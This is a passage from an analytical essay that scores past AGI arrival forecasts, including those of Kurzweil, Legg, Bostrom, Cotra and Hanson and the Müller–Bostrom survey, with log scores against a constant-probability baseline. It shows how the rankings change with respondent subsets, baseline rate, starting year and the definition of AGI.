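The survey's rank depends on which respondents are counted. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people who had attended conferences in Oxford about AGI that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, and that group's median date was 2040. The 29 responses from the hundred most-cited AI authors had a median of 2050, with a 10% chance by 2024. Counting only those 29 lowers the survey's score for 2027–2030 from −3.5 to −4.0, below Kurzweil's and about level with the baseline.

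A different survey from the same period would have scored far worse. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, the organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results. Of 123 people, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Only three people chose 11 to 25 years, the answer that includes 2027–2030. Treating the votes as probabilities gives 2027–2030 about 0.65%, for a score of −7.3. The audience included many prominent researchers and students funded by the US military research agency DARPA, so "AI experts in the 2000s" can score decently or terribly depending on which group we pick.

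### The people who expected a long wait

Hanson comes last by more than four bits if AGI arrives by 2040, and first in his cohort if it arrives later. Without the 0.1% minimum, he would score −11.3 instead of −10.0 for an arrival in 2027–2030. Some people remember his view as "a century or more", and recording it as exactly 100 years improves his score to −6.3, which is still the lowest in his cohort and 2.2 bits worse than the baseline.

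Removing the long-timeline predictors can't change the order of those who remain, because each log score depends only on that person's own forecast, but it can change who appears to win. Dropping everyone whose median was after 2050 removes the whole latest cohort (Cotra's model, Karnofsky and the AAAI fellows). If AGI then arrived after 2040, Bostrom would come first in the merged list with −0.9, but only because the forecasts that gave that outcome a much higher probability had been removed.

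Within the latest cohort, Cotra scores higher than Karnofsky, and Karnofsky higher than the fellows, if AGI arrives at any time by 2040. This order is firm, even though Karnofsky's score may be a little too low because he said "more than 10%" by 2036. He would need to have meant about 19% to match Cotra's score for 2027–2030. If AGI arrives after 2040, the order reverses, and the gap between Cotra and the fellows is only 0.3 bits.

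The baseline leads Cotra even though the two forecasts have almost the same median. A constant 2% chance per year starting in 2020 reaches 50% in early 2054, and Cotra's model reaches it in 2053. But her model gives only about 1.2% a year in the late 2020s, and more later. The baseline therefore scores better by half a bit if AGI arrives in 2027–2030, and Cotra's model scores better by a quarter of a bit if it arrives in 2031–2040.

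The ranking also depends on the choice of a 2% baseline. If AGI arrives in 2027–2030, Cotra's model beats any constant chance below about 1.3% a year. A 1% baseline would have scored −4.8, behind her model, and a 3% baseline would have scored −3.4.

The cohort's cut-off date matters just as much. In August 2022, eight months after the cut-off, Cotra raised her probability by 2030 to 15%, about double her model's figure. If her probability for each year rose by the same factor, her score for 2027–2030 would improve by about one bit, enough to beat the 2% baseline.

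### Merging the cohorts

If AGI arrives between 2027 and 2030, the ranking with one entry per person and all cohorts combined is, from best to worst, Legg, the Müller and Bostrom survey, Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom, Vinge, Cotra, Karnofsky, the AAAI fellows and Hanson. Apart from Hanson's, every forecast made before 2014 ranks above every later one.

We should expect the opposite, because the later forecasters had seen much more evidence, including the rise of deep learning, the use of large neural networks that underlies current AI. The scoring also favored them, because they couldn't lose points for years that had already passed. For that reason alone, the baseline's score improves from −4.5 to −3.9 when its starting year moves from 1999 to 2020. Adjusting for this makes the later forecasts look slightly worse. Compared with a 2% baseline starting in the same year as each forecast, Legg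 is ahead by 2.0 bits, and Kurzweil and the survey by about 0.6 each, while Cotra is behind by 0.5 and Karnofsky by 1.5.

But this doesn't mean that people got worse at forecasting AI. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil are on the list because they became famous for expecting superhuman machines within a few decades, whereas the latest group consists of a survey, a model and a cautious essayist. The 2006 conference results suggest that ordinary researchers in the earlier period would have done worse than Cotra.

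Cotra's first place among the people in the latest cohort also depends partly on whom else we found. Anyone who named 2030 at the start of 2021 would score −2.1 under the wide rule, the same as Legg and 2.3 bits better than Cotra. Daniel Kokotajlo's version of Cotra's spreadsheet, which has a median of around 2030, would score about the same if we dated it to 2021.

Merging also makes the choice of starting date more likely to mislead. When we score everyone from January 2026, Vinge rises from sixth to second, ahead of Kurzweil and the survey. A reader who saw only that ranking would think that Vinge, who expected AGI by about 2014, had made one of the best forecasts on record. If AGI arrives in 2027–2030, Legg stays first and Hanson last, whichever starting date we use.

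### One arrival date for different events

The table uses the same arrival date for every forecast, but the forecasts were about different things. Bostrom meant an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His survey with Müller asked about machines that match a typical person in most professions. Its median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching that level, and a 75% chance within thirty years. Using one date for both forecasts is unfair unless superintelligence follows very quickly.

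If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and superintelligence in 2033, we should score Kurzweil, Legg and the survey on 2027–2030, but Vinge and Bostrom on 2031–2040. Bostrom would still beat the baseline by about 0.3 bits. Vinge would fall from slightly above the baseline to 0.6 bits below it, because he gave the 2030s so little probability.

Moravec's forecast of 2040 was for a robot that could move around freely. He thought that movement and perception would be among the last human skills for computers to master, so he presumably expected purely intellectual AGI somewhat earlier. Under the wide rule this hardly affects his score, since a date of 2035 would score −4.0 for an arrival in 2027–2030, compared with −4.1 for 2040.

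Some people would say that AGI, weakly defined, has already arrived. If we date its arrival to 2026, Legg has the best score in his cohort by 1.7 bits, and the four earliest forecasters are nearly tied again. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg distinguishes minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which he expects three to six years later. His 2011 post didn't make this distinction, but his score is about the same whether the event he forecast arrives in 2027–2030 or in 2031–2040.

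For Kurzweil, the definition could matter a lot. Forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a computer will pass the Turing test in his bet with Mitch Kapor by the end of 2029, in answer to a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* If Kurzweil wins the bet but AGI in the stronger sense doesn't arrive until after 2040, his 2005 forecast will have been right about the test but will score worse than the 2% baseline on AGI.
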